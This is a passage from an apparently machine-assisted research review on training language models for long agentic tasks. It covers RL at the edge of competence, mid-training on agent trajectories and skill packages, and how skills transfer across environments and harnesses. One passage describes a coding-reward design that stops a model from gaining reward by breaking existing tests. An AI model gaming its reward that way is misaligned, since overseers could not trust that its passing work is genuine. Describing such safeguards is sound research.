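The proportion of wrong answers in the training data also matters. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) studied models that learn from their own answers to steadily harder problems. The models memorised their past mistakes and kept repeating them, but still improved at new problems as long as wrong answers did not dominate the data. When the researchers added enough wrong answers, performance at the next level of difficulty fell sharply.

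### Can RL supply the missing length?

The crafting models learned long plans by copying examples, which doesn't help a developer who has none. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested whether practice can replace such examples. They used a program to generate arithmetic word problems about settings such as a zoo or a school, each with a known number of operations. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with RL on problems of a chosen difficulty, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

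On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised the score for a single attempt but did not change pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues found with web-trained models. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved. Training on problems that were already easy or far too hard did not have this effect. The paper calls the range in between the model's "edge of competence".

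So RL can lengthen a model's chains of reasoning, provided the model sometimes succeeds at slightly longer ones. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested a case where it never does. Qu taught three small web-trained models two operations on strings of five digits. The first moves the leading digit to the end, and the second adds three to the leading digit and drops any carry. Applied in that order to 47210, they give 72104 and then 02104. All three models learned each operation almost perfectly, but when given sequences of two to four operations, they failed all 64 attempts at each of 150 problems.

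RL on such sequences left two of the three models at zero. After training on 100 worked examples of sequences, Qwen3-1.7B, one of these two, solved 6.4% of the test problems on a single attempt, and RL then raised this to 45.2%. After 300 examples, RL raised its score from 75.1% to 98.8%. The third model, Gemma-3-1B, reached 47.6% through RL without any such examples. Apparently it could already solve enough problems for RL to start from. In the training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL, though it had solved none of the 150 other problems in a separate test.

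Another of Qu's results suggests that a model can begin to combine skills before it has mastered each one. Some of the models were trained on the second operation only within 300 worked sequences. RL raised their scores on sequences from almost zero to between 17% and 40%, but they still failed nearly every time when asked to perform that operation alone.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested larger web-trained models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on data-structure operations such as inserting a value into a list or a search tree. One copy of each model practised single operations and another practised sequences of them. Practice on single operations often improved those operations but did little for sequences, while practice on sequences improved both. The difference was clearest on tasks in which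 separate branches of work have to merge, as the two halves of the Ruby Matrix do. On those tasks, every model was nearly perfect at the single operations, but the scores of the copy trained on them soon fell to almost zero on whole problems as the problems grew. Both copies trained for the same number of steps, but a sequence contains several operations, so the second copy may also have had more practice at each operation.

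This seems to contradict the algebra experiments of Wang, Li and colleagues, in which practice on single operations made some previously unsolved chains solvable. The results probably differ because the models were not equally good at single steps to begin with. When single steps are unreliable, improving them makes errors less likely at every point in a chain. Once they are nearly perfect, the model still lacks the ability to keep track of intermediate results and choose the next step, which it can practise only on whole tasks.

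There is less agreement about how to provide those whole tasks. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) recommends supervised fine-tuning on the separate skills first, then RL on composed tasks, and reports that supervised fine-tuning on composed tasks failed to generalise. He et al. also found that models fine-tuned on worked solutions did well on problems of familiar size but much worse on larger ones, and that RL generalised better to the larger ones. The crafting models, by contrast, learned long plans by imitation alone, but their tests reused known recipes at lengths included in the training data, which is easier than combining skills in a way no example has shown.

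Combining imitation with RL may be better than either alone. Zhang, Neubig and Yue divided a fixed compute budget between imitating solutions (mid-training) and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. They counted each RL problem, with its six attempts, as equal to about 20,000 tokens of mid-training. On the hardest problems, the combination beat RL alone by 10.8%. Using a fifth of the budget for RL gave the highest single-attempt scores on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which were near the limit of what the model could do, while using four-fifths worked better on problems with 15 to 20.

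### What a world without web text leaves open

Models in the crafting game and the word-problem world train only on targeted data. The experiments compare short demonstrations with long ones, or copying with practice, but none compares targeted data with more web text. They therefore cannot show how much of a web-trained model's planning comes from web text, or how much targeted data would replace that text.

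The absence of web text could skew the results in either direction. Web data includes recipes, assembly instructions and project plans, from which a model may learn the general method of working backwards from a goal. The model might then need far fewer long plans than the thousands the crafting models needed. But web data also includes many plans that fail or break off, and the collapse after flawed demonstrations suggests that these could do harm. The small-world experiments show that both effects are possible, but not how large either is in web-trained models.

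They also leave out much of what makes real work hard. The recipes never change, the game always reports results correctly, and one recursive procedure solves every task. A model might learn that procedure from a modest number of demonstrations, whereas no single procedure fixes every bug. The longest plan has 12 steps, far fewer than a typical attempt to fix a real software bug. Practicing parts of a task does not replace practicing whole tasks, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to real work because it also appears in web-trained models. He and colleagues saw preliminary signs of it on real tool-calling benchmarks.

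Artificial worlds might be useful for producing training data as well as for testing models. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, 2026) trained models first on data from grids whose cells keep changing according to rules set by neural networks with random weights, and then on ordinary text. The first stage used only 164 million tokens and contained no language, yet it improved later language modelling by up to 6%, more than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of good natural text did. The study measured how well the models predicted text, so it provides little evidence about long tasks. But it suggests that some of what models learn from web text is general structure that they could learn elsewhere.

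An intermediate design keeps some ordinary text and adds a known set of skills. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of solved reasoning puzzles, then used RL on new combinations of the operations in those puzzles. For the same total compute, mixing the puzzles into the last part of pretraining and throughout RL gave higher accuracy than keeping the stages separate, and the model solved more puzzles at least once in 16 attempts. The same design could measure how much each kind of data contributes if a second model were trained with more general text in place of the puzzles.

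## Does it help to add records of agents at work before the final training stage?

Researchers can use mid-training to compare agent trajectories with an equal amount of web text, which they could not do with the artificial worlds. In most published experiments, however, the comparison model skipped mid-training, so the models differed in the amount of training as well as the kind. In the few experiments where the comparison model was trained on an equal amount of ordinary text, agent data still produced better results, though by a smaller margin on most tests.

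### How developers make the records

Long records of agents at work are scarce on the web, so developers have to produce most of them. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a way to turn text into such records, called trajectories. The team picks out passages that describe procedures with several steps, defines a function for each step, and generates a conversation in which a user makes a request and an agent calls the functions. For example, a hotel's help page might explain how to move a booking to another date. The functions would then find the booking, check for free rooms and change the date. The team can make the example harder by hiding a detail such as the booking number, so that the agent has to look it up first.

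This conversation is written without running any software, so the tool replies in it may be wrong. The LongCat team therefore also makes records from working programs. It writes small Python versions of a set of tools and maps which tools need another tool's output. It then picks a chain of calls that works, generates a request that the chain would satisfy, runs the code, and checks the final contents of the database. These records are more reliable, but the team has to build the tools first.

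Using live services for every record would be expensive. In *REDSearcher*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their search agent made about 100 tool calls per task before RL. To produce mid-training data cheaply, they had a language model invent sets of tools and write the tools' replies. For long searches, the model would cost too much and its replies might contradict each other, so they built a local imitation of the web from Wikipedia and stored web pages.

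Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, created training records without making any new tool calls. They generated questions from stored facts, asked a model for a plan and a first action, and kept the answers that a second model judged likely to lead to the right facts. They also reused attempts that had been discarded in earlier training. At each step of an old attempt, a model proposed alternative actions. The new record listed all the options, identified the one the agent had chosen, gave the real reply, and ended by stating whether the attempt had succeeded.

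In *TRAJLONG*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filtered records of agents doing real software and office tasks for users who had agreed to this use. They removed attempts in which the agent made the same call four or more times in a row, or in which more than 70% of the tool replies were errors. They treated recovery from an error as a reason to keep an attempt, which fits the finding from small models that mistakes do less harm when the record includes the repair.

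Finally, the developer mixes the trajectories with other text. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a mixture of 20.3 billion tokens in *MidTool*. More than half of it, about 10.8 billion tokens, comes from existing web pages, PDFs and code that the researchers selected for technical content. Another 7.7 billion are questions and trajectories that a language model wrote from those documents. Only 1.8 billion are trajectories built around real tool interfaces or collected from agents at work.

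### Why not leave it to post-training?

Su and colleagues gave an early argument for adding agent data before post-training. Otherwise, a general-purpose model has to learn how to act during post-training while also learning to match expert demonstrations, and they argue that these goals conflict. Demonstrations also cover few of the ways a long task can unfold, so the model may copy particular sequences without learning to choose between actions. Su and colleagues' experiments test whether adding agent data earlier helps, but they do not show that this conflict was the original problem.

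A second argument is that RL needs a model that already succeeds at some tasks. For this reason, the LongCat team added agent trajectories to the mid-training of its 560-billion-parameter model. It compared the new recipe with its older one on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The new recipe produced a higher pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. The team reported this result as a plot and did not say whether both models were trained on the same number of tokens.

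Jiang and colleagues tracked their models during RL in synthetic environments. The mid-trained models started with higher rewards and improved faster. The models without mid-training had almost caught up in reward by the later steps, but they still scored lower on separate benchmarks. Rewards in the synthetic environments therefore understated the difference between the models.

To test the timing more directly, Peng and colleagues replaced 30% of the fine-tuning data with their own material, keeping the total number of tokens the same. On SWE-bench Pro, which has longer software tasks than SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 24.2% to 31.1%. When they instead mid-trained the model on 40 billion tokens that included the same kind of material, then applied the original fine-tuning, the score was 36.4%. The gain from changing the fine-tuning data is good evidence that the material is useful,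 because the model received no extra tokens. The higher score with mid-training is weaker evidence for using the material earlier, because that model also received far more training.

### Gains over models with no mid-training

The main *MidTool* experiment used Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Models with and without mid-training received the same supervised fine-tuning, and in half the comparisons the same RL as well. Jiang and colleagues then tested them on τ²-Bench, BFCLv3 and MCP-Universe. BFCLv3 checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right values. MCP-Universe uses real tool servers, for example for controlling a browser or looking up financial data.

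| Model and later training | BFCLv3, overall | τ²-Bench, one attempt | MCP-Universe, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, fine-tuning | 39.7% to 50.3% | 8.5% to 12.2% | 1.7% to 5.0% |
| 4B, fine-tuning and RL | 39.5% to 54.2% | 13.0% to 20.0% | 2.2% to 10.1% |
| 8B, fine-tuning | 47.6% to 51.1% | 10.4% to 14.8% | 3.4% to 3.9% |
| 8B, fine-tuning and RL | 45.8% to 55.1% | 17.6% to 21.3% | 5.0% to 9.5% |

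Each cell shows the score without mid-training, then the score with it. Scores are higher with mid-training in all twelve comparisons. They also rose on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, which tests longer exchanges, from 15.5% to 26.6% for the fine-tuned 4B model and from 25.3% to 32.3% for the 8B model.

The results behind the overall scores were uneven across tasks. The percentages for MCP-Universe imply that it had 179 tasks, and that the 4B model with RL completed 4 of them without mid-training and 18 with it. Fifteen of those 18 were in financial analysis. No model completed any web search tasks, with or without mid-training. On τ²-Bench, mid-training lowered the same 4B model's score on airline tasks from 31% to 20% but raised its score on shop tasks from 18% to 34%.

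Search agents trained on search data improved more consistently. Su and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base about 300 billion tokens of mid-training in two stages, first with contexts of 32,000 tokens and then with 128,000. The mid-trained model did better in all twelve combinations of three fine-tuning sets and four benchmarks. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, the gains were 4.5, 11.3 and 14.3 percentage points. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, they were 5.8, 1.0 and 2.9 points. The version of GAIA they used has only 103 questions, so the 1.0-point gain is a single question.

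Chu and colleagues added their data in steps and fine-tuned the model after each one. The model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 42.8 to 47.4. The first step, practice at extracting relevant facts from documents, added only 0.35 points. More than half of the gain came from the last step, which added simulated tool use and long searches. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, the whole sequence raised the score from 26.8 to 38.8.

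Peng and colleagues reported the largest gains in software. Their 14-billion-parameter model improved from 42.1% to 54.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and their 30-billion-parameter model from 36.5% to 51.1%. On NL2Repo, which asks an agent to build a whole software library from a description, the smaller model's score rose from 6.2 to 15.0. On search tasks, the smaller model gained 8.4 points on finance questions, lost 0.8 points on BrowseComp, and stayed level on SealQA, a benchmark with conflicting search results.

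None of these studies gave the comparison model extra tokens of ordinary data, while the mid-trained models received about 20 billion extra tokens in *MidTool*, 40 billion in *TRAJLONG* and 300 billion in the study by Su and colleagues. The gains may therefore come from more training rather than better targeting. This is a particular concern for *TRAJLONG*, because 30 of its 40 billion tokens were code, books, papers, web pages and other general material. *TRAJLONG*'s comparison model also had only fine-tuning to adjust to position settings designed for very long contexts, which may have lowered its scores.

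### Gains over the same amount of ordinary text

Jiang and colleagues also trained a copy of their 4B model on 20 billion tokens of Dolmino, a general mid-training mixture, and then applied the same fine-tuning. Its BFCLv3 score rose from 39.7% to 43.1%, compared with 50.3% for the *MidTool* mixture. Additional training on general data therefore accounts for about a third of the original 10.5-point gain, but almost none of the gain on the multi-turn part, where Dolmino raised the score by only 0.6 points. Dolmino slightly lowered the single-attempt score on τ²-Bench, and the model no longer completed any tasks on MCP-Universe. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with the 8B model or after RL.

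The same experiment included partial mixtures, but only the full mixture improved every score. Using only the selected web pages, PDFs and code gave 42.3% on BFCLv3, slightly less than Dolmino, so picking out technical documents was no better than using a general mixture on this test. Adding trajectories built around tool interfaces raised the score to 47.6% but cut the τ²-Bench score to 4.2%, half the model's score with no mid-training. Adding the questions and trajectories written from documents gave 44.7% on BFCLv3 and 9.0% on τ²-Bench. The partial mixtures were probably smaller than the full one, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference.

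Even with equal token counts, *MidTool* has one other advantage, because much stronger models, including GPT-5 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, wrote most of the material it added to the documents. Dolmino also contains some model-written text, but that text was not made to teach tool use. The gain could come partly from the stronger models' knowledge and partly from the kind of task they wrote about.

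Sun, Li and Cheng (2026), in *SPT*, tested a source of targeted training data that depends less on stronger models. A skill package is a set of instructions that people write for AI agents, often with scripts, templates and reference files. One package might explain how to plan a comparison of two versions of a web page, with a separate file on how many visitors the test needs. Unlike a trajectory, which records one attempt, a package describes how to do a kind of task in general. The researchers collected 38,040 public packages, or about 348 million tokens, and removed packages that contained material from their benchmarks.

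They then compared skill packages with equal amounts of Dolmino and AgentBank, an older collection of agent trajectories. They used base models of three sizes that had completed only general pretraining, and averaged results over five training runs. The table gives the mean score on four tool-use benchmarks after fine-tuning on examples of function calls.

| Mid-training data | 1.6B model | 3B model | 7B model |
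|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 21.4 | 28.5 |
| General text | 18.2 | 25.8 | 33.3 |
| Agent trajectories | 20.6 | 28.5 | 44.1 |
| Skill packages | 25.4 | 38.4 | 53.5 |

Models trained on agent trajectories scored higher than those trained on general text, by 2 to 3 points at the smaller sizes and by almost 11 at the largest. The ranking was the same at every size when the models were fine-tuned on general instructions instead. This is the cleanest evidence that agent trajectories teach models something about tool use that the same amount of training on ordinary text does not.

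The evidence is much weaker for long tasks. Most of the 7B model's extra gain from trajectories came from two benchmarks that test whether it picks the right tool and calls it correctly. On APTBench, which tests individual decisions from longer agent tasks rather than whole tasks, trajectories beat general text by only 0.8 to 2.1 points across all model sizes and both kinds of fine-tuning. Skill packages beat it by 3.7 to 9.9 points. Sun and colleagues did not test the models on long interactive work.

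Skill packages may also have had an advantage in subject matter. About 44% of the AgentBank tokens concern household tasks in simulated homes, and only 11% concern code, command lines or databases, while 36% of the skill packages concern software. A fairer test would compare instructions and trajectories for the same tasks.

How the benefit changes with model size is unclear. In the skill experiment, the advantage of trajectories over general text grew with size. In *MidTool*, the gain on BFCLv3 after fine-tuning shrank from 10.5 points in the 4B model to 3.5 in the 8B model, perhaps because the larger model had already learned more of what the mixture covers. These models are all small by current standards. The LongCat comparison used a much larger one, but it has no control known to have trained on the same number of tokens.

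### Arrangement and mixture

A raw trajectory may be poor training data even if the agent did well. The agent's own reasoning, actions and replies made up only 22.5% of the tokens in the coding trajectories that Peng and colleagues collected, and 9.8% in the search trajectories. The rest was mainly material such as tool output, which the model also learns to predict unless the developer excludes it from the training objective, a method called masking. Even then, the model has to process it as context.

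*TRAJLONG* instead turns the trajectory into questions. In the calendar example, one question might ask the model to reproduce the second file the agent opened, and another might require it to combine an error message with a passage from a different file. A third might ask what the date function looked like just before the last edit, which the model can work out only by following all the earlier edits. A program can check some of the answers by replaying the edits, and a stronger model writes out the solutions.

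With equal token counts and the same 30 billion tokens of general material, the questions beat both raw and masked trajectories on all seven benchmarks in the comparison. The differences were often small. On SWE-bench Verified, the questions scored 54.4%, raw trajectories 53.6% and masked trajectories 53.2%. On SWE-bench Pro, the questions led raw trajectories by half a point. These scores are averages of three attempts per task, and differences of this size could easily be chance. The lead was larger on finance questions, at 2.7 points. On SWE-bench Verified, raw trajectories and general text were enough to produce most of the 12-point gain over the model with no mid-training. A run with 40 billion tokens of general material and no trajectories would show how much of that gain came from the trajectories.

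Arrangement mattered more for skill packages, where an instruction often refers to another file. Sun and colleagues placed each supporting file right after the line that first mentioned it. Putting the same files in random order lowered the 1.6B model's average score from 22.1 to 16.1. A model can learn how an instruction and a file are related when it reads them together, but may learn little more than the vocabulary from separate fragments.

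The proportion of general text had an even larger effect. With the same number of training tokens, the 1.6B model scored 38.6 on a mixture of 30% skill packages and 70% Dolmino, compared with 22.1 on skill packages alone and 15.6 on Dolmino alone. A second general corpus gave almost the same result, with 37.6 for the mixture and 9.1 for the general text alone. Mixtures with 20% to 50% skill packages scored higher than either source alone, and scores fell quickly above 50%. In the small-world experiments, too, mixing solved puzzles into general training worked better than keeping them in a separate stage.

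This also weakens the comparison between skill packages and trajectories. Mixing in general text raised the score for skill packages by 16.5 points, four times their lead over pure trajectories in the same model. Sun and colleagues did not try mixing AgentBank's trajectories with general text, so trajectories might have gained as much from it.

### Losses in general ability

Most of the measured losses in general ability are small. Across six combinations of model and fine-tuning, mid-training on skill packages alone changed the average score on six general benchmarks by −0.85 to +0.51 points compared with no mid-training. For the 1.6B model, the best mixture scored 58.6, against 59.3 for Dolmino alone. Trajectories caused a slightly larger loss in one case, lowering the 3B model's general average by 1.9 points.

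Results on other tests are less complete. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, the average over all four benchmarks rose, but the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, fell from 32.3 to 31.3. Su and colleagues found gains on the same exam with all three fine-tuning sets, so agent data does not necessarily weaken expert knowledge. The three main *MidTool* benchmarks all test tool use, so they cannot show whether mid-training weakened the model's other abilities.

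## Do skills learned in one practice environment carry over to others?

In mid-training, a model learns from records of other agents' work, while in RL it does the work itself in an environment that a developer built. The developer hopes the skills will carry over to tasks that have no training environment. Agents that practise in a single environment improve a lot there but only slightly, if at all, elsewhere. Skills transfer better when agents practise in many environments, although most tests of this use new environments that resemble the training ones.

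### One round of practice

An RL environment supplies a task, responds to the agent's actions and scores the outcome. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this cycle the generation-execution-feedback loop. After each attempt, the environment resets to the same starting state.

The environment resets between attempts, so attempts at the same task are comparable, as the GRPO algorithm requires. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the calendar bug, and three pass and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each success gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would be +2.65 and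 the others' −0.38, so a rare success affects the model more strongly than a common one.

Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt included an edit that broke two tests, training makes that edit more likely along with the repair that followed. Training favors useful actions only over many attempts, because they occur more often in the successful ones. For each token the model wrote, the algorithm divides the token's new probability by its probability at the time of the attempt, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It also clips the ratio, so that changing a probability by a large amount in one update brings no added benefit.

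The formula does not distinguish a general skill from a trick that works only in one environment. What the model learns depends on what earns reward in that environment. In their coding experiment, Mehta and colleagues kept the model from earning reward by breaking old functions to add new ones. They gave no reward to an attempt that broke any existing test, and otherwise set the reward to the fraction of new requirements met. An attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements without breaking a test scored 0.25, while one that met all 12 but broke one of a hundred older tests scored 0.

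### Practice in one environment, tests in five

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured transfer directly in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They took Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained a separate copy in each of five text environments, and tested every copy in all five. The agent buys a product that fits a description in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, makes Minecraft items in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld, and moves around a grid and handles objects in BabyAI. The table gives the 7B model's average score over eight attempts per task.

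| Practised in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.23 |

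WebShop practice added 57.9 points in WebShop and an average of 4.75 in the other environments. Across all five copies of the model, the average gain was 41.5 points in the environment where a copy practiced and 3.4 in the others. The 3.4 overstates how broadly skills carried over, because much of it comes from BabyAI, where the untrained model already scored 67 and every copy that practiced elsewhere improved. Without BabyAI as a test, the average gain in other environments is 1.7 points. On SearchQA and ALFWorld, practice elsewhere brought no gain on average.

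Transfer was strongest from SearchQA to WebShop, which both depend on searching. Training in SearchQA raised the model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained one searched for the important details and picked them out of the results.

The worst result came from practice in BabyAI, which raised the model's BabyAI score by 21.8 points but lowered its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and WebShop doesn't, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on the list. That may be right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same practice raised the smaller 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The 3B model's ALFWorld score fell instead, from 13.2 to 4.5. The scores have no error bars, so some of these changes may be specific to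 one training run.

Skills learned in other environments are hard to carry over to ALFWorld because it responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens," which gives a model trained elsewhere no hint about what to try next.

### Adding a second environment

Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then in another, covering all 20 ordered pairs, and found little forgetting. On average, the score in the first environment fell by 2 points after practice in the second. The largest loss was 9 points, in TextCraft after SearchQA.

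Earlier practice did not, however, make the model better at the second environment. In the paper's detailed results, sequential training scored lower than training in the second environment alone in 15 of the 20 pairs, and 2.3 points lower on average. An agent that practised in ALFWorld before BabyAI scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for one trained only in BabyAI. The paper nevertheless states that sequential training matches or exceeds training in the second environment alone.

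Practising in a second environment also added little to the model's scores in the three environments it had still not practised in. Averaged over all the pairs, those scores were 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 points after practice in one environment. Practice in BabyAI was still harmful. A model that had practised in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, and further practice in BabyAI lowered this to 23.0.

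Xi and colleagues also trained a model on all five environments mixed together, and the results were close to those from training on them one after another. A single model can therefore have all five skills at once. The tests covered only those five environments, so they don't measure whether the skills carry over to a new one.

### When practice lowers scores elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), a group mainly at Meta, found worse transfer with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, they trained it in one of WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, or SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. They ran each experiment three times. In their main set of runs, training raised the model's score in its training environment by 20 to 61 points and lowered all twelve scores in the other environments, by 4.4 points on average.

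The starting model may explain part of the difference from Xi's results. Before RL, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on trajectories from three of the four environments, because it almost never succeeded in SciWorld without this fine-tuning. Some of the later losses may come from the model forgetting what it had just learned. Llama models also lost more of their existing skills than Qwen models did in the algebra experiments described earlier.

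Models trained in realistic environments did not do best in other environments. A model trained in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, scored 13% in SciWorld, while one trained in ALFWorld, whose chores resemble SciWorld's tasks, scored 10%. Both scored below the model's 18% before RL. Liu and colleagues found that scores in other environments held up best after training in environments that combine long tasks with a lot of text to read at each step. Four environments are too few to establish this, so the researchers tested the effect of the amount of text by experiment.

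The researchers added irrelevant text to what the agent saw in half of its attempts. For example, an agent doing household chores might read that a monitor in the room showed a shopping page. After WebShop practice with such distractions, the model scored 25.8% in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% after practice without them and 21.9% before RL. Of the nine scores in environments the model hadn't practiced in, this was the only one to rise above its starting point. The distractions mostly made the declines smaller, which is still useful because they take almost no effort to add.

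### Hundreds of environments

One or two environments are too few to show whether variety helps. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 by hand, each a program that generates endless problems of one type and checks the answers. The problems include sorting a list, completing a Sudoku and finding the integral of a function. The researchers set 50 environments aside and trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the rest, using the same procedure each time. All four models did better on the 50 unseen environments when trained on a larger collection.

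Even one of these environments can produce unlimited problems, so a shortage of data cannot explain the result; the models needed different kinds of problems. Training on the environments also improved scores on ordinary reasoning benchmarks. One small model had stopped improving after 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on 136,000 problems. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on the 400 environments raised its average on six benchmarks by 3.4 points, while 3,600 more on the old problems raised it by 0.5.

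However, the model answers each of these puzzles in a single reply. It never has to act, read a result and recover from a mistake, so the experiment supports varied practice but doesn't show that it helps on long tasks.

Studies of tool-using agents suggest the same, but with weaker controls. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four agent tests rose from 18.4% with no practice environments to 38.5% with about 2,000. Roughly half of that rise came from one web search test, and some of it must come from doing any RL at all. Adding environments helped less after the first 500. *ToolVerse* (2026) reports that going from 100 environments to 422 raised scores on τ²-Bench, the simulated customer service tasks, from 27.3% to 32.4%. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), which studies computer-operating agents, more environments brought only a modest gain when the total amount of data stayed fixed. That experiment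 trained agents on a teacher's output instead of using RL.

### More environments, more tasks or more attempts?

A developer with a fixed budget can build new environments, write new tasks for existing ones, or let the model attempt the same tasks more often. If Zhang and colleagues are right that agents adapt to new environments only after practice in many, the first option should bring the best return. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the return on each option. They defined the loss L as −log of the success rate on held-out tests and fitted

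L = K·D^(−α) + L∞

where D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts per task, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. A larger α means a faster improvement. For an 8-billion-parameter model doing mathematics with a Python tool, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts.

These exponents imply that a developer would need about 5 times as many environments, 14 times as many tasks, or 550 times as many attempts to halve the part of the loss that more data can remove. The last figure is far outside the 32-fold range that He and colleagues tested, but it shows how soon extra attempts stop helping. When the researchers varied environments or tasks, they kept the number of attempts and training updates the same, so greater variety did not mean more practice. The order of the three exponents was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and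 type of work.

The experiments by He and colleagues count different things as environments. In the mathematics experiment, every environment is a version of the same Python tool. One version might keep variables between calls, for example, while another clears them. In the other kinds of work, He and colleagues could separate such variations from new "worlds," such as an unfamiliar code repository, app or website. The exponent was 0.44 for new worlds, 0.28 for new versions of the tools (about the same as for new tasks), and 0.07 for new content in a familiar world with familiar tools. These results agree with a test that Zhang and colleagues propose, which counts two environments as different only if an agent could tell them apart by what it observes when it acts.

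Adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments to do them in. Two runs with equal compute, split differently between environments, tasks and attempts, ended 14 points apart. But the final tests were mostly similar to the training: coding agents were tested on new repositories and web agents on new tasks. The results show that practice in many repositories helps in a new repository, but not whether it helps with other kinds of work, such as accounting.

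Training on more types of environment can also hurt performance. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, trained agents on up to 200 environments that show their state as pictures. With total compute fixed, performance fluctuated as they added environment types, and sometimes fell. A single model trained on a mixture of environments scored 10.7% lower than separate specialists for each environment when the environments used pictures, but only 1.3% lower when the same environments described everything in text. Agents that misread the picture cannot learn much from the environment's rules, and the updates from different environments conflicted more often. With compute fixed, adding environments also reduces practice in each, so an agent may leave each one before learning anything worth transferring.

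### Changing the software around the model

BabyAI's list of valid actions suggests that a model may learn how to use a particular interface instead of how to do the task. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by keeping the tasks the same and varying the harness. They made three versions of each part of the harness, which included the instructions, the tools, the format of the results, the handling of old messages and the working procedure. One version of the tools replaced informative names with meaningless ones and added tools that did nothing.

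Five components with three versions each give 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. The researchers chose 18, so that every version of one component appeared equally often with every version of another. Each pair of components has nine combinations, so the number of harnesses in a balanced set must be a multiple of nine. A standard bound for such designs requires at least 11, which makes 18 the smallest balanced set. They trained models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on office-like computer tasks and tested them with 18 other harnesses.

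The 30B model that practised in one harness scored 59.8% in that harness and 48.1% in unfamiliar ones. The model that practised in 18 harnesses scored 59.6% in the same harness and 58.6% in unfamiliar ones. Nearly 12 points of the first model's score had depended on the interface, and practising in more harnesses removed most of this dependence while lowering the score in the original harness by only 0.2 points. The gain extended to Claude Code, a commercial harness that differs from all 243 others, where the 4B model scored 39.0% on the same benchmark after single-harness practice and 45.4% after multi-harness practice.

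On the unfamiliar harnesses, the 4B model scored 37.3% after practice in one harness, 47.9% after practice in 18 harnesses chosen at random, and 52.8% after practice in the balanced 18. Most of the benefit came from variety. Practice in all 243 harnesses with the same budget worked less well than the balanced 18, even though the full set included the harnesses in the test. The model may have had too little practice with each one.

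Renaming tools is probably the easiest way for a developer to add variety to training, since it takes far less work than building a new simulated company. It lets a model use an existing skill in other software, but it does not teach the skills needed for a different kind of work.

### From office work to software

The most striking evidence for distant transfer comes from Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells training tasks of the kind it tested. Its coding experiment already showed transfer over a moderate distance. After RL on 1,700 coding tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code solved 82.0% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 67.4%, in a harness not used in training. On SWE-Marathon, where tasks involve building complete systems and can take an agent hours, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. Mehta and colleagues included no tasks that long in training,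 but four extra solved tasks are weak evidence on their own.

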